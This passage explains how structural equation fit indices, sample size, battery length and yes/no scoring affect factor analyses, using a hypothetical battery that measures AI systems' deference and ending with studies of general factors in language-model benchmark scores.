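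Kenny advises against computing the CFI when the baseline model's RMSEA is below .158. If a model has an RMSEA of .05 and a TLI of .90, the baseline's RMSEA must be √(.0025/.10), or .158. With a lower baseline RMSEA, a model with an RMSEA of .05 can't reach a TLI of .90. For eight items, the limit corresponds to correlations of about .20. Kenny also describes a five-item scale with a TLI of .95. If the researcher adds seven variables for randomly assigned experimental conditions, which are uncorrelated with one another, the TLI might fall below .90 because the baseline model assumes uncorrelated variables and now has a much lower RMSEA.

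Even in such a case, a low CFI is a reason to look at the loadings. Items that correlate at .15 have loadings of about .39, so the factor explains only 15 per cent of the variance in each answer. One factor may describe the correlations well enough, but whether a system defers on a given prompt depends mostly on other things.

### SRMR: the gap in the correlations

The standardised root mean square residual needs neither a baseline nor a chi-square. The analyst subtracts each correlation implied by the model from the observed one, squares the differences, averages them and takes the square root:

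SRMR = √[Σ(rᵢⱼ − r̂ᵢⱼ)² / (p(p + 1)/2)]

Here r is an observed correlation and r̂ is the corresponding correlation implied by the model. The sum runs over every distinct entry in the correlation matrix, including the diagonal, or 36 entries for eight items. An SRMR of zero means a perfect fit. The chi-squares of 70 and 1,028 are not enough to calculate the SRMR, because it depends on the individual correlations.

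The SRMR is the easiest of the four indices to interpret. In the hypothetical population where the fact and flattery factors correlate at .9, the one-factor model has an SRMR of about .02, so the correlations it implies are typically off by about that much. But the SRMR is an average, so it can be small even when the model has a serious local fault. If two near-duplicate prompts correlate .18 more strongly than the model implies and everything else fits perfectly, the SRMR is only .18/√36, or .03.

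Unlike the RMSEA, the SRMR does not correct for sampling error or the number of parameters. With 101 respondents, a correlation of .25 has a standard error of about .09, so a sample SRMR will be well above zero even if the model is correct. Kenny notes that this upward bias is greatest in small samples and in models with few degrees of freedom.

### The confidence interval and the test of close fit

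An RMSEA of .05 could come from a chi-square of 70 with 1,001 respondents or from a chi-square of 25 with 101, but the two cases have different confidence intervals. To calculate the interval, a program finds the two noncentrality values that would put the observed chi-square at the 95th and 5th percentiles of its distribution. For a chi-square of 70, those values are about 28 and 79. Converting each to an RMSEA gives a 90 per cent interval of .038 to .063, so the evaluator can say the model is slightly wrong but probably not badly wrong.

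With 101 respondents the interval runs from 0 to about .105. By TIBCO's rule of thumb, values below .05 indicate a very good fit and values above .10 an inadequate one, so this sample is compatible with both. TIBCO therefore puts its main emphasis on the interval. The problem is worse with few degrees of freedom. In one of Kenny's examples, a chi-square of 2.098 on 1 df with 70 respondents is not significant, yet it gives an RMSEA of .126. Its interval runs from 0 to about .37, so the data provide almost no information about the fit.

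Browne and Cudeck also suggested replacing the hypothesis of exact fit with one of *close fit*, that the population RMSEA is at most .05. Programs such as Amos print the p-value for this test as PCLOSE. With 1,001 respondents and 20 df, the evaluator would reject exact fit at the 5 per cent level if chi-square exceeded 31.41, but would reject close fit only if it exceeded about 97. The observed chi-square of 70 gives p < .001 for exact fit and p = .48 for close fit.

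The result p = .48 does not show that the fit is close, because a small sample makes the test of close fit easy to pass, as it does the exact test. MacCallum, Browne and Sugawara (1996) therefore also described a test whose null hypothesis is that the fit is *not* close, so a significant result supports the model. At the 5 per cent level, the evaluator can claim close fit only if the upper end of the 90 per cent interval is below .05. In the example the upper end is .063, so the evaluator can reject neither hypothesis and cannot tell whether the fit is close.

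### Planning the number of respondents

The 1996 paper also gave researchers a practical way to choose a sample size. A planner who uses the method of Satorra and Saris has to specify an entire alternative model, including its loadings. MacCallum, Browne and Sugawara required only an RMSEA for the null hypothesis, another for the alternative, the degrees of freedom and the significance level. Each RMSEA, written ε, gives a noncentrality parameter:

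λ = (N − 1) × df × ε²

The computer finds the critical value from the null distribution, then calculates how often the alternative distribution exceeds it. MacCallum, Lee and Browne (2010), in *The Issue of Isopower in Power Analysis for Tests of Structural Equation Models*, work through a model with 20 df and 200 respondents, which would suit the deference battery. If the true RMSEA is .10, the close-fit test has a power of .84. They also calculated how large the true RMSEA must be for the close-fit test to reach that power of .84 in other designs:

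| Degrees of freedom | N = 100 | N = 200 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | .188 | .143 | .106 |
| 20 | .126 | .100 | .079 |
| 50 | .102 | .083 | .069 |
| 100 | .088 | .074 | .064 |

A one-factor model has 5 df with five items, 20 with eight and 104 with sixteen. Longer batteries need fewer respondents for this purpose because the same RMSEA means a larger total misfit when there are more df, and a larger total is easier to detect. For example, an RMSEA of .08 means a total misfit of .032 over 5 df but .64 over 100 df.

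In the 1996 paper, the required sample size falls as the degrees of freedom (df) increase. To have an 80 per cent chance of rejecting close fit when the true RMSEA is .08, a researcher needs 3,488 respondents for a model with 2 df, such as one for a four-item battery, 435 for a model with 20 df and 132 for a model with 100 df. Meeting these sample sizes does not guarantee that the evaluator could detect a second disposition, because the calculation is based on the total amount of misfit, regardless of its source.

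### Hu and Bentler's cutoffs, 1999

By the 1990s many researchers accepted a model if its CFI or TLI exceeded .90, though little evidence supported this convention. Hu and Bentler (1999) tested such rules by simulation in *Cutoff Criteria for Fit Indexes in Covariance Structure Analysis*. They created populations with a known structure, drew samples, fitted correct and incorrect models, and counted how often each cutoff rejected a correct model or accepted an incorrect one.

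Every population had 15 items and three factors, with five main items per factor, loadings of .70 to .80 and factor correlations of .30, .40 and .50. In the "simple" structure each item loaded on one factor, while in the "complex" structure some items also loaded on a second. Hu and Bentler drew 200 samples at each of six sizes (150, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000) under seven conditions, several with non-normal scores.

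They made the simple models wrong by fixing one or two factor correlations at zero, and the complex models wrong by fixing one or two secondary loadings at zero. The SRMR was most sensitive to a missing factor correlation, while RMSEA, CFI and TLI were most sensitive to missing loadings. A missing factor correlation raises the SRMR because it produces many large residuals at once. If two factors correlate at .50 and the model fixes that correlation at zero, all 25 correlations between their items should be about .28 (.50 × .75 × .75), but the model implies that they are zero.

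For all but one of the indices they recommended, Hu and Bentler concluded that the conventional cutoff had to change. With maximum likelihood estimation, they suggested these values as signs of a relatively good fit:

| Index | Suggested value |
|---|---|
| CFI and TLI | close to .95 or higher |
| RMSEA | close to .06 or lower |
| SRMR | close to .08 or lower |

The verdict on a model's fit can be close. In the deference example, the RMSEA of .05 and CFI of .95 meet the criteria but the TLI of .93 does not, although all three summarise the same two chi-squares.

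Hu and Bentler wrote "close to" before each cutoff value and warned that no single cutoff works equally well across sample sizes, estimators and distributions. They recommended reporting the SRMR together with one of the other indices, since each could miss an error that the other caught. They found that their cutoffs for RMSEA and TLI rejected too many correct models in small samples, and advised against relying on those two indices with 250 respondents or fewer.

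They also did not claim that a model meeting the criteria has the right number of factors. Every population and every fitted model had three factors, so they did not simulate the error that matters most for the deference battery, which is fitting one factor where there are two.

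## 2000 to 2023: small samples, long batteries and the dispute over cutoffs

Hu and Bentler based their cutoffs on 15 items, at least 150 respondents and maximum likelihood estimation. An evaluator with 25 AI systems, 5,000 prompts and pass-or-fail scores meets none of those conditions. Psychologists often didn't meet them either, and from about 2000 methodologists worked out how the chi-square test and the fit indices behave under other conditions.

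### Small samples

The chi-square statistic for a correct model of the eight deference items still reaches the critical value of 31.41 in one sample out of twenty. In those samples, the RMSEA is at least √[11.41/(20 × (N − 1))], which is .024 with 1,001 respondents, .076 with 101 and .154 with 25. An evaluator with 25 systems could easily report an "inadequate" fit for a correct model.

Shorter batteries are worse. The table gives the RMSEA that one correct one-factor model in twenty reaches or exceeds:

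| Battery | N = 25 | N = 101 | N = 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 items (2 df) | .288 | .141 | .045 |
| 5 items (5 df) | .225 | .110 | .035 |
| 8 items (20 df) | .154 | .076 | .024 |

With four items and 101 respondents, a correct model fails an RMSEA cutoff of .06 about 26 per cent of the time. Kenny, Kaniskan and McCoach (2015) examined this problem mathematically and by simulation in *The Performance of RMSEA in Models With Small Degrees of Freedom*, and advised against computing the RMSEA when both the degrees of freedom and the sample are small. They recommended instead freeing some of the parameters that the model had fixed. An evaluator with four items could let the residuals of two similar prompts covary and check whether the estimated covariance is far from zero. The SRMR and CFI depend less on the degrees of freedom, so they are more useful for short batteries.

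Moving the cutoff doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an evaluator wants to accept 95 per cent of correct models and reject 95 per cent of wrong ones. With 20 df and 101 respondents, an RMSEA cutoff can do both only if the wrong models have a population RMSEA of about .12 or more. With 25 respondents the figure is about .25, and with 1,001 it is about .04.

### Why long batteries inflate chi-square

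All these figures assume that T follows a chi-square distribution when the model is correct. In theory it does so as N grows while the number of items stays fixed, but the theory doesn't specify how large N has to be for a given battery. *Structural Equation Modeling With Many Variables*, a review of the problem, reports that a test at the 5 per cent level can reject a correct model 100 per cent of the time, even with normally distributed data. According to *What Causes the Mean Bias of the Likelihood Ratio Statistic*, a key element of the problem is that T averages well above its degrees of freedom when there are many items.

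The simplest example is a battery of items that are unrelated in the population. The baseline model is then correct, and T equals −(N − 1) times the logarithm of the determinant of the sample correlation matrix. The determinant shrinks when some items predict another, which always happens slightly by chance in a finite sample. On average, k unrelated items explain k/(N − 1) of the sample variance in the next item. With 201 respondents, 49 items explain about a quarter of the variance in the fiftieth. That item adds −200 × ln(1 − 49/200), or about 56, to T, but under the chi-square distribution it would add only 49 on average.

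Over all p items, these surpluses add up to roughly p³/6N. The standard deviation of T is about p, so T is too high by about p²/6N standard deviations. With 201 respondents, the excess is about .05 standard deviations for 8 items and about 2 for 50. The approximation therefore fails once p² is no longer small compared with N.

*A Note on the Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Exploratory Factor Analysis* (2020) works out the limits for exploratory factor analysis and confirms them by simulation. It also offers an explanation for the common complaint that analysts who add factors until the test stops rejecting the model tend to end up with too many. An evaluator who followed that procedure with a long battery would probably attribute dispositions to the AI system that it doesn't have.

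A correction by Maurice Bartlett, described below, makes it possible to estimate how often the test would reject a correct one-factor model at the 5 per cent level:

| Items | Degrees of freedom | N = 201 | N = 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 6% | 5% |
| 20 | 170 | 11% | 6% |
| 50 | 1,175 | 75% | 12% |
| 100 | 4,850 | practically 100% | 54% |

Simulations have produced errors of this size. *The Model-Size Effect on Traditional and Modified Tests of Covariance Structures* (Herzog, Boomsma and Reinecke, 2007) tested correct factor models with 48 to 960 degrees of freedom on normally distributed data and found false rejection rates of up to 70 per cent.

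Researchers initially attributed inflated fit statistics to the degrees of freedom. Moshagen (2012), in *The Model Size Effect in SEM*, found that with the number of items held constant, neither the degrees of freedom nor the number of free parameters had a systematic effect, but that adding items caused severe bias. Shi, Lee and Terry (2018) found that the number of free parameters also matters, but agreed that the degrees of freedom alone can't account for the inflation.

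The inflation also affects fit indices that use chi-square. Yuan (2005) had asked whether the confidence intervals that standard software prints for fit indices cover the true misfit as often as they should. Maydeu-Olivares, Shi and Rosseel (2017) compared intervals for models with 10 to 60 items and found that the RMSEA intervals were accurate only in small models. With 30 or more items, they wrongly suggested that models did not fit closely, particularly with fewer than 500 respondents. Intervals based on the SRMR were generally accurate even with 60 items and non-normal scores.

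A long battery can also make a real fault look trivial, because the RMSEA spreads the misfit over all the degrees of freedom. If two near-duplicate prompts cause a misfit of .05, the RMSEA is .05 in a battery of 8 items but .007 in a battery of 50.

### Correcting the statistic

Bartlett's correction multiplies T by a number slightly below 1 to bring its average back to the degrees of freedom. For p items and k factors, the multiplier is

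1 − (2p + 4k + 5) / (6(N − 1))

With 50 items, one factor and 201 respondents, the correction multiplies T by .91. This lowers the average T of a correct model from about 1,292, which is above the critical value of 1,256, to about 1,175.

Bartlett's formula applies to exploratory factor analysis, where every item may load on every factor. It suits the one-factor model, which is the same in exploratory and confirmatory analysis, but it doesn't account for loadings that a confirmatory model fixes at zero. Swain's 1975 correction is more general. It takes the inflation for p items when the model has no free parameters and subtracts the inflation for a smaller matrix with as many distinct entries as the model has free parameters. For the 50-item example, its multiplier is also .91.

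Yuan, Tian and Yanagihara (2013), in *Empirical Correction to the Likelihood Ratio Statistic for Structural Equation Modeling*, considered most earlier corrections heuristic. They kept Bartlett's principle but found the multiplier empirically. Their statistic controls false rejections reasonably well if the sample size is at least 50 and at least twice the number of items, so 100 respondents would be enough for a 50-item battery. Herzog and his coauthors had recommended Swain's correction for large models with roughly normal scores. Shi, Lee and Terry later compared four corrections, including Swain's and Bartlett's, and found that Yuan and colleagues' correction generally performed best in large models.

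Scores that aren't normally distributed need a further correction, and the cause of the non-normality may matter. Jobst, Auerswald and Moshagen (2022), in *The effect of latent and error non-normality on corrections*, point out that earlier simulations had usually made item scores non-normal without separating two causes. In the deference battery, a few systems might be extremely deferential, which would skew the factor, or each prompt might draw unusual answers from a few systems for reasons specific to that prompt, which would skew the residuals. Jobst and colleagues simulated skewed factors and skewed residuals separately to evaluate six versions of the test statistic.

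These corrections restore the intended rate of false alarms, but they don't make a small sample more informative about whether there is a second disposition.

### More items than respondents

No multiplier can make the test work when there are more items than respondents. Two points lie on a straight line, so with two respondents, any two items on which they differ have a correlation of 1 or −1. The determinant of their correlation matrix, 1 − r², is then zero.

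The same thing happens with 150 respondents and 150 items. After the evaluator subtracts each item's average, 150 respondents can differ in at most 149 independent ways, so some weighted sum of the items is identical for everyone. With 5,000 items, there are at least 4,851 such sums. This makes the covariance matrix S *singular*, meaning its determinant is zero. The maximum likelihood discrepancy contains ln|S|, and zero has no finite logarithm, so the evaluator can't compute the test statistic T. The baseline model has the same problem, so the usual RMSEA, CFI and TLI can't be computed either. With 5,000 items, the evaluator would need at least 5,001 respondents to compute T, and many more for T to follow a chi-square distribution.

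An evaluator who estimates the loadings by another method can still calculate the SRMR. But with 150 respondents, the SRMR is biased upward, so even a correct model would have a value of about .08, Hu and Bentler's limit.

There are four common ways around the problem, and each has a cost.

The evaluator can analyse a subset of the items. A random 20 of the 5,000 would allow an ordinary test, but the result might depend on which 20 were drawn, and the chance that they would include both items in a particular pair of near-duplicates is only about 1 in 66,000. Repeating the analysis with other subsets helps, but agreement among the results is weaker evidence than it seems because the same 150 respondents answered all the items.

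A *parcel* is the sum of several items, treated as one item. Parcels have more nearly normal scores and stronger loadings than single items, but they can hide a second factor. Suppose the deference items measure two tendencies, one on facts and one on flattery, which correlate at only .4, and each item loads at .7 on its own factor. If each of four parcels combines one fact item with one flattery item, all the parcels correlate at .57 and a one-factor model fits perfectly. If two parcels contain only fact items and two contain only flattery items, the correlations are .66 within each pair and .26 between pairs, and the one-factor model fails. The answers are the same in both analyses, so an evaluator who uses parcels has to know the battery's structure already or risk assuming what the model is supposed to test.

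In *two-stage scoring*, the evaluator calculates a score for each part of the battery and then analyses the scores. This is convenient when the battery consists of ready-made benchmarks, but it assumes that each part measures one thing, and it usually treats the scores as free of error. If two scores have reliabilities of .70 and .80 and measure the same disposition, they will correlate at √(.70 × .80), or about .75. An evaluator who ignored the error would conclude that the scores measured related but distinct dispositions.

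Finally, a Bayesian analyst can add a *prior*, a probability distribution representing which parameter values are plausible before seeing the data. The prior might keep the residual correlations near zero. A related technique adds a constant to every item's variance, which makes the matrix invertible. The results then depend partly on the prior or the constant. With 150 respondents and about 12.5 million correlations, that dependence could be strong, so the evaluator should repeat the analysis with different priors.

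### Yes/no answers and rating scales

Many AI evaluations record only whether a system passed each prompt. Ordinary correlations between these pass/fail results are misleading because they depend on how many systems pass each prompt. If half the systems pass one prompt and a tenth pass another, the correlation can't exceed .33, even if every system that passes the second also passes the first. Prompts with similar pass rates can reach higher correlations, so a factor analysis may group prompts by difficulty instead of content.

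The *tetrachoric correlation* addresses this by assuming that a continuous, normally distributed tendency lies behind each yes/no answer, and that a respondent gives way when the tendency passes a threshold. The analyst estimates each threshold from the proportion who give way, then finds the correlation between the two tendencies that would produce the observed table of answers. Suppose that among 300 respondents, 100 give way on both prompts, 100 on neither, 50 on only the first and 50 on only the second. The ordinary correlation is .33 and the tetrachoric correlation is .50.

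The *polychoric correlation* extends the idea to rating scales, with one threshold between each pair of neighbouring categories. Rhemtulla, Brosseau-Liard and Savalei (2012), among others, studied when this extra work is necessary. Treating ratings as ordinary numbers distorts results most when there are fewer than five categories and the answers are heavily lopsided. The deference battery's scale from 0 to 10 has enough categories, but its scores could well be lopsided.

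Tetrachoric correlations are unreliable in small samples. If 25 systems answer two prompts and only two or three fail each prompt, there may be no system that fails both. The estimate then approaches −1, even though the data provide very little information about the true correlation.

After estimating these correlations, analysts usually fit the model by *weighted least squares*, which minimises a weighted sum of the squared gaps between observed and implied correlations. The full version uses the sampling variances of all the correlations and the covariances between them. A 50-item battery has 1,225 correlations, and therefore 750,925 of these variances and covariances. Diagonally weighted least squares (DWLS) uses only the 1,225 variances. Unweighted least squares (ULS) weights every correlation equally.

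The usual cutoffs don't carry over to these methods, because each method measures misfit on its own scale. In the hypothetical population where the fact and flattery factors correlate at .9 and all loadings are .7, the one-factor model has an RMSEA of .049 and a CFI of .983 under maximum likelihood, but an RMSEA of .029 and a CFI of .997 under ULS.

Fit indices can miss larger faults just as easily. In simulations with 4,800 population matrices, ULS and DWLS consistently gave a lower RMSEA and a higher CFI than maximum likelihood. Every one-factor model with a maximum likelihood RMSEA of .10 had a ULS RMSEA below .06. Some three-factor models with a CFI of about .77 under maximum likelihood had a CFI above .95 under ULS. For yes/no items to which only about 7 per cent of respondents would say yes, the DWLS RMSEA stayed below .03 even for the most badly misspecified models. This is the worst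 result for safety testing, because many safety batteries look for failures at least that rare.

In 2021, Victoria Savalei proposed a way to keep the fit indices from being inflated. *Understanding Fit Indices in OpenMx and umx*, a guide to two R packages, explains that her method takes the loadings from least squares but calculates the misfit with the maximum likelihood function. Another option is the SRMR, which changes little between estimation methods because it depends on the estimated loadings and not on the function that produced them.

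### Strong loadings and poor fit

One would expect better items to give better fit indices, but for the RMSEA the opposite is often true. The table shows the population fit of a one-factor model when eight items really measure two factors:

| Loadings | Correlation between factors | RMSEA | CFI | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .4 | .9 | .011 | .994 | .007 |
| .7 | .9 | .049 | .983 | .021 |
| .9 | .9 | .163 | .940 | .035 |
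| .4 | .4 | .058 | .773 | .042 |

In the first three rows, the model makes the same structural error of treating two factors that correlate at .9 as one. Only the loadings differ, but as they increase the RMSEA goes from excellent to very poor. This happens because maximum likelihood scales each gap between the actual correlations and the model's by the variance that the factor leaves unexplained. That is 84 per cent of each item's variance when the loadings are .4, which makes the gaps relatively small, but only 19 per cent when they are .9, so the same error is easier to detect.

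The last row is more worrying because two factors that correlate at only .4 are hardly one disposition, yet the RMSEA and SRMR both meet Hu and Bentler's criteria. The CFI, which is stricter when items correlate weakly, does not. An evaluator who relied on the RMSEA would accept the model in the last row and reject the one in the third, where a single score would work almost perfectly.

In *The Thorny Relation Between Measurement Quality and Fit Index Cutoffs in Latent Variable Models*, McNeish, An and Hancock (2018) argued that an RMSEA of .20 can indicate acceptable fit when loadings are around .90, and that .06 can indicate poor fit when they are around .40. An evaluator of AI systems may run into this problem after averaging each system's score over many runs. Averaging removes noise and strengthens the loadings, which will usually make the RMSEA worse if the model is even slightly wrong.

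*Why Psychological Assessment Needs to Start Worrying About Model Fit*, an editorial, calls loadings, sample size and the number of items nuisance parameters because they change the fit indices without changing how wrong the model is. It supposes that 99 per cent of researchers in the field would conclude from good index values that a test measures one thing, and says this conclusion may or may not be correct.

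### Cutoffs for one model at a time

If the right cutoff depends on the model, the analyst can work out a new one for each model. Daniel McNeish and Melissa Wolf developed a procedure for this called *dynamic fit index cutoffs*, which in effect repeats Hu and Bentler's simulation with the analyst's own number of items, loadings and sample size.

For the deference battery, the program would treat the estimated one-factor model as the true population, draw several hundred samples from it and record the fit indices. It would then create a second population in which the model is wrong, for example by adding correlations of .30 between the residuals of some items, and fit the one-factor model to samples from that population too. If at least 95 per cent of the samples from the second population and no more than 5 per cent of those from the first exceeded some RMSEA value, that value would become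 the cutoff. The program would repeat this with more residual correlations to give cutoffs for several degrees of error.

With few respondents, the two sets of results may overlap so much that no cutoff separates them. This is useful to know, because an evaluator using a fixed cutoff would have accepted or rejected the model anyway. But the procedure also depends on a conventional choice to treat residual correlations of .30 as the error worth detecting. An evaluator who is worried about a second disposition should simulate that instead.

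Recent work has mostly moved toward tailored cutoffs. In *Why We Need to Abandon Fixed Cutoffs for Goodness-of-Fit Indices*, Groskurth, Bluemke and Lechner (2024) varied the estimation method, number of items, answer format, loadings, sample size and factor correlation in one large simulation. They recommended replacing fixed cutoffs with tailored ones. In a 2026 tutorial, Boivin, Veilleux and colleagues use the R package *dynamic* to teach the procedure for setting these cutoffs, which no longer takes much programming.

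### The exact test and approximate fit

Researchers who use tailored cutoffs still assume that a wrong model can be good enough. Paul Barrett rejected that assumption in *Structural Equation Modelling: Adjudging Model Fit* (2007) and proposed that journals ban fit indices as evidence that a model is acceptable. In his view, a significant chi-square shows that the model fails to explain the data, and researchers should find out why. Leslie Hayduk and colleagues agreed in *Testing! Testing! One, Two, Three* (2007). They added that the amount of misfit is a poor guide to how serious the underlying error is, so a model that fails the chi-square test may be seriously wrong even if its RMSEA is small.

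The table of loadings supports Hayduk, because a harmless error produces about eight times as much misfit as a serious one. The misfit F₀ is .53 in the third row, where one score would be enough, and .07 in the fourth, where it would not.

Supporters of approximate fit reply with the older objection that no model is exactly true, so an evaluator who discards every rejected model will soon have none left. As an alternative, Barrett proposed judging a model by the practical consequences of accepting it, such as how accurately it predicts something outside the data. This standard is reasonable, but applying it takes more work than reading a p-value, and many studies collect no outcome to predict.

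Some researchers accept approximate fit but not cutoffs. Marsh, Hau and Wen (2004), in *In Search of Golden Rules*, criticised researchers who had turned Hu and Bentler's cautious suggestions into universal requirements. One of their objections is that an evaluator using a cutoff can become less likely to reject a wrong model as the sample grows. If a wrong model has a population RMSEA of .05 with 20 degrees of freedom, and the evaluator rejects any model with a sample RMSEA above .06, the chance of rejecting it is about 35 per cent with 101 respondents, 9 per cent with 1,001 and 0.1 per cent with 5,001. Lowering the limit to .05 wouldn't settle the matter, since later simulations found little support for that or any other universal value, with or without a confidence interval.

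Barrett and Hayduk are right not to excuse a significant result, at least when the sample is large enough for the length of the battery or the analyst has corrected the statistic. Their opponents are right that an evaluator also needs to know how large the misspecification is, but a global index measures this badly. For the deference battery, a direct estimate of the correlation between the fact and flattery factors would be more useful than either the test or a global index. Whatever the RMSEA, a single score is justified for most purposes if that estimate is .95 with a narrow interval, but not if it is .4.

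### How many respondents are enough

Textbooks often recommend ten respondents per item. With 80 respondents for the eight deference items, the exact-fit test would have only about a 16 per cent chance of detecting a misfit of .05. The rule also doesn't prevent false rejections in long batteries. The inflation depends on p²/N, which equals p/10 under the rule and so grows with the number of items, p. An evaluator who followed the rule and used the uncorrected test would reject a correct one-factor model about 7 per cent of the time with 8 items, 23 per cent with 50 and 54 per cent with 100.

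The number of respondents an evaluator needs depends on the purpose. Wolf, Harrington and colleagues (2013), in *Sample Size Requirements for Structural Equation Models*, simulated a range of models and found requirements from 30 to 460 respondents. Strong loadings and several items per factor reduced the number. If the evaluator only wants to control the false rejection rate, Yuan and colleagues' condition of twice as many respondents as items is a better guide than ten per item, provided the evaluator uses their correction. The evaluator has to calculate power separately, starting from the fault the test should detect, such as a second disposition.

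Barrett suggested that journals reject studies with fewer than 200 respondents outright, unless the population is small or restricted. AI systems may qualify for the exception, since only a limited number of distinct models exist. A journal could then accept the evaluator's study of 25 respondents, but the sampling error would be just as large.

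## 2023 to 2026: many AI models as the respondents

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) published one of the early factor analyses of language models, *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, with 29 models as the respondents. Each model was a row of data, and its scores on 27 tasks were the columns. Later researchers kept this layout but usually used whole benchmarks (published sets of test questions) as the columns. A benchmark score adds up hundreds or thousands of items, so it is a very large parcel and can hide several abilities.

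### The first general factors

Burnell and colleagues used exploratory factor analysis on scores from HELM, an evaluation suite from Stanford University. They chose the number of factors by *parallel analysis*, which compares each eigenvalue of the correlation matrix with those from random data of the same size whose variables are unrelated, and keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues are larger. The first eigenvalue is the largest variance that any weighted sum of the standardised scores can have, if the squared weights add up to 1. Each later eigenvalue is the largest variance such a sum can have if it is uncorrelated with the earlier sums. They found three factors, which were reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

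With 29 models and 27 tasks, the comparison with random data is essential, because chance correlations in such a small sample would give a first eigenvalue above 3 even if the tasks were unrelated. A chi-square test would have been almost meaningless. Bartlett's correction would multiply the statistic by .58, and Yuan and colleagues require at least 54 respondents for their own correction.

*Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-Like Capabilities in Large Language Models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used a much larger sample, 591 models. Ilić and Gignac sorted 12 tests into four broad abilities and used confirmatory factor analysis. The tests correlated at .73 on average, and a general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives the usual figure for human intelligence tests as 40 to 60 per cent. Ilić and Gignac called their factor artificial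 general ability, but thought the scores were better evidence of achievement than of intelligence.

The 65.6 per cent measures how strong the factor is, not how well the model fits. Correlations this strong also make it easy to get good values on some fit indices. If twelve tests all correlate at about .73, the baseline model has an RMSEA of about .43, so a one-factor model with a poor RMSEA of .10 would still have a CFI of .96.

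### How model size can imitate a common factor

The general factor in Ilić and Gignac's study correlated at about .6 with the models' parameter counts. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size. Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so differences in size may explain the correlations between test scores.

Suppose four benchmarks have nothing in common except that scores on each rise with model size. Each standardised score is then aᵢ × size + residual, where aᵢ is the benchmark's correlation with size. If the residuals are unrelated, two benchmarks correlate at

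rᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ

This is the one-factor equation with size in place of the disposition. Benchmarks that correlate with size at .8, .7, .6 and .5 would produce the same six correlations as the first worked example, and all their tetrads would be zero. A one-factor model would fit perfectly by the chi-square test and by every fit index. A researcher could not tell from any amount of data on the four benchmarks that the factor was each model's published size.

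The deference battery has the same weakness. Larger systems might keep their answer to a disputed sum because they are better at arithmetic, and reject a false medical claim because they know more medicine. The two items would then correlate even without a general tendency to defer.

An analyst who knows each model's size can check how much correlation between benchmarks remains among models of the same size. If every benchmark correlates with size at a and with every other benchmark at r, the remaining correlation is (r − a²)/(1 − a²). It is zero if size explains all the correlation between benchmarks.

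Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, made this check with data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of openly available models, which closed in March 2025. The sample had 4,395 models and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult puzzles such as spotting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. For each subtask, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicted the score from the logarithm of the parameter count. Size explained between 12 and 52 per cent of the variance. After Kearns subtracted the predicted scores, the average correlation between subtasks fell from .64 to .48.

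By the formula above, a fall from .64 to .48 corresponds to a typical a² of .31, so size alone would produce an average correlation of about .31, roughly half the original. Adjusting for size did not reduce the number of factors, since parallel analysis suggested five before the adjustment and six after.

Kearns also fitted factor models with and without size as a cause of the factors. In the simplest model, a single factor accounted for 72 per cent of the subtasks' shared variance. The preferred model included size and stretched the scores at both ends of their range to straighten the S-curves. Its largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent, and Kearns presents the disappearance of the dominant factor as a benefit of this model. A model with the stretched scores but no size variable gave almost the same shares (41, 37 and 14 per cent), so the change of scale apparently broke up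 the dominant factor, and accounting for size added very little.

The fit statistics are also worse when size is included. With stretched scores, the model had a chi-square of 1,547 and an RMSEA of .062 without size, and 2,127 and .068 with it. Adding size brings 14 more degrees of freedom, because the model allows size to affect the 19 subtasks only through the five factors. The larger chi-square suggests that size also affects some subtasks directly. Kearns prefers the model with size because it does better on two criteria that weigh likelihood against the number of parameters. That advantage is unsurprising, since size helps to predict the scores whether or not the factors are right.

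### Removing the release date

Developers of the most capable models rarely publish parameter counts, so later studies used the release date instead. Newer models are trained with more computing power, better data and better methods, all of which can raise many scores at once. The analyst regresses each benchmark's scores on the release date and analyses the residuals, which show whether a model scored higher or lower than expected for its time.

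Krakauer collected scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025, of which 19 had complete data on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. The first principal component (the weighted sum behind the first eigenvalue) accounted for 90 per cent of the variance before the adjustment and 77 per cent afterwards. All ten correlations among the residuals were positive, averaging .71.

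*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Each row was one model at one reasoning setting, and 96 of these configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step computer tasks, and Zhu asked whether these "economic" benchmarks measured something distinct from the other eight. Zhu fixed four hypotheses and their thresholds in a plan before the analysis.

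In a model with three factors, the first factor accounted for 74.5 per cent of the common variance, and release date explained about half of the variation in its scores. Removing the date trend lowered the share to 59.6 per cent. This fall of 14.9 points just missed the planned threshold of 15, so Zhu reported that the hypothesis was not met. The 95 per cent interval, which matters more than the near miss, runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7.

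| Study | Respondents | Variable removed | Measure of dominance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | 4,395 | Parameter count | First eigenvalue, share of total variance | 62% | 49% |
| Krakauer | 19 | Release date | First eigenvalue, share of total variance | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | 96 | Release date | First of three factors, share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |

In all three studies, most of the dominant dimension remained after the adjustment. Parallel analysis still retained exactly one factor in Krakauer and Zhu's data, so a linear date trend does not fully explain the correlations.

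The correlation that remains after adjustment need not reflect a general ability, because parameter count measures scale imperfectly. Two models of equal size may have had very different amounts of training. Suppose that a model's true scale, including its data and training, explained the whole average correlation of .64 in Kearns's data, and that parameter count correlated with true scale at .7. Adjusting for parameter count would then remove only .64 × .49, or .31, from both the shared and the total variance of the scores. That would leave a correlation of .33/.69, or .48, which is the figure Kearns found. Release date is an even cruder measure of scale, and a linear adjustment removes only part of a trend that speeds up or slows down.

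The adjustment can also remove too much. If larger or newer models score higher because they have more of one general ability, subtracting the trend discards real variation in that ability. Zhu makes the same point about adjusting for date. The adjusted figures describe differences among models of similar size or age, which is what a buyer choosing between current models needs, but they can't show what caused the trend.

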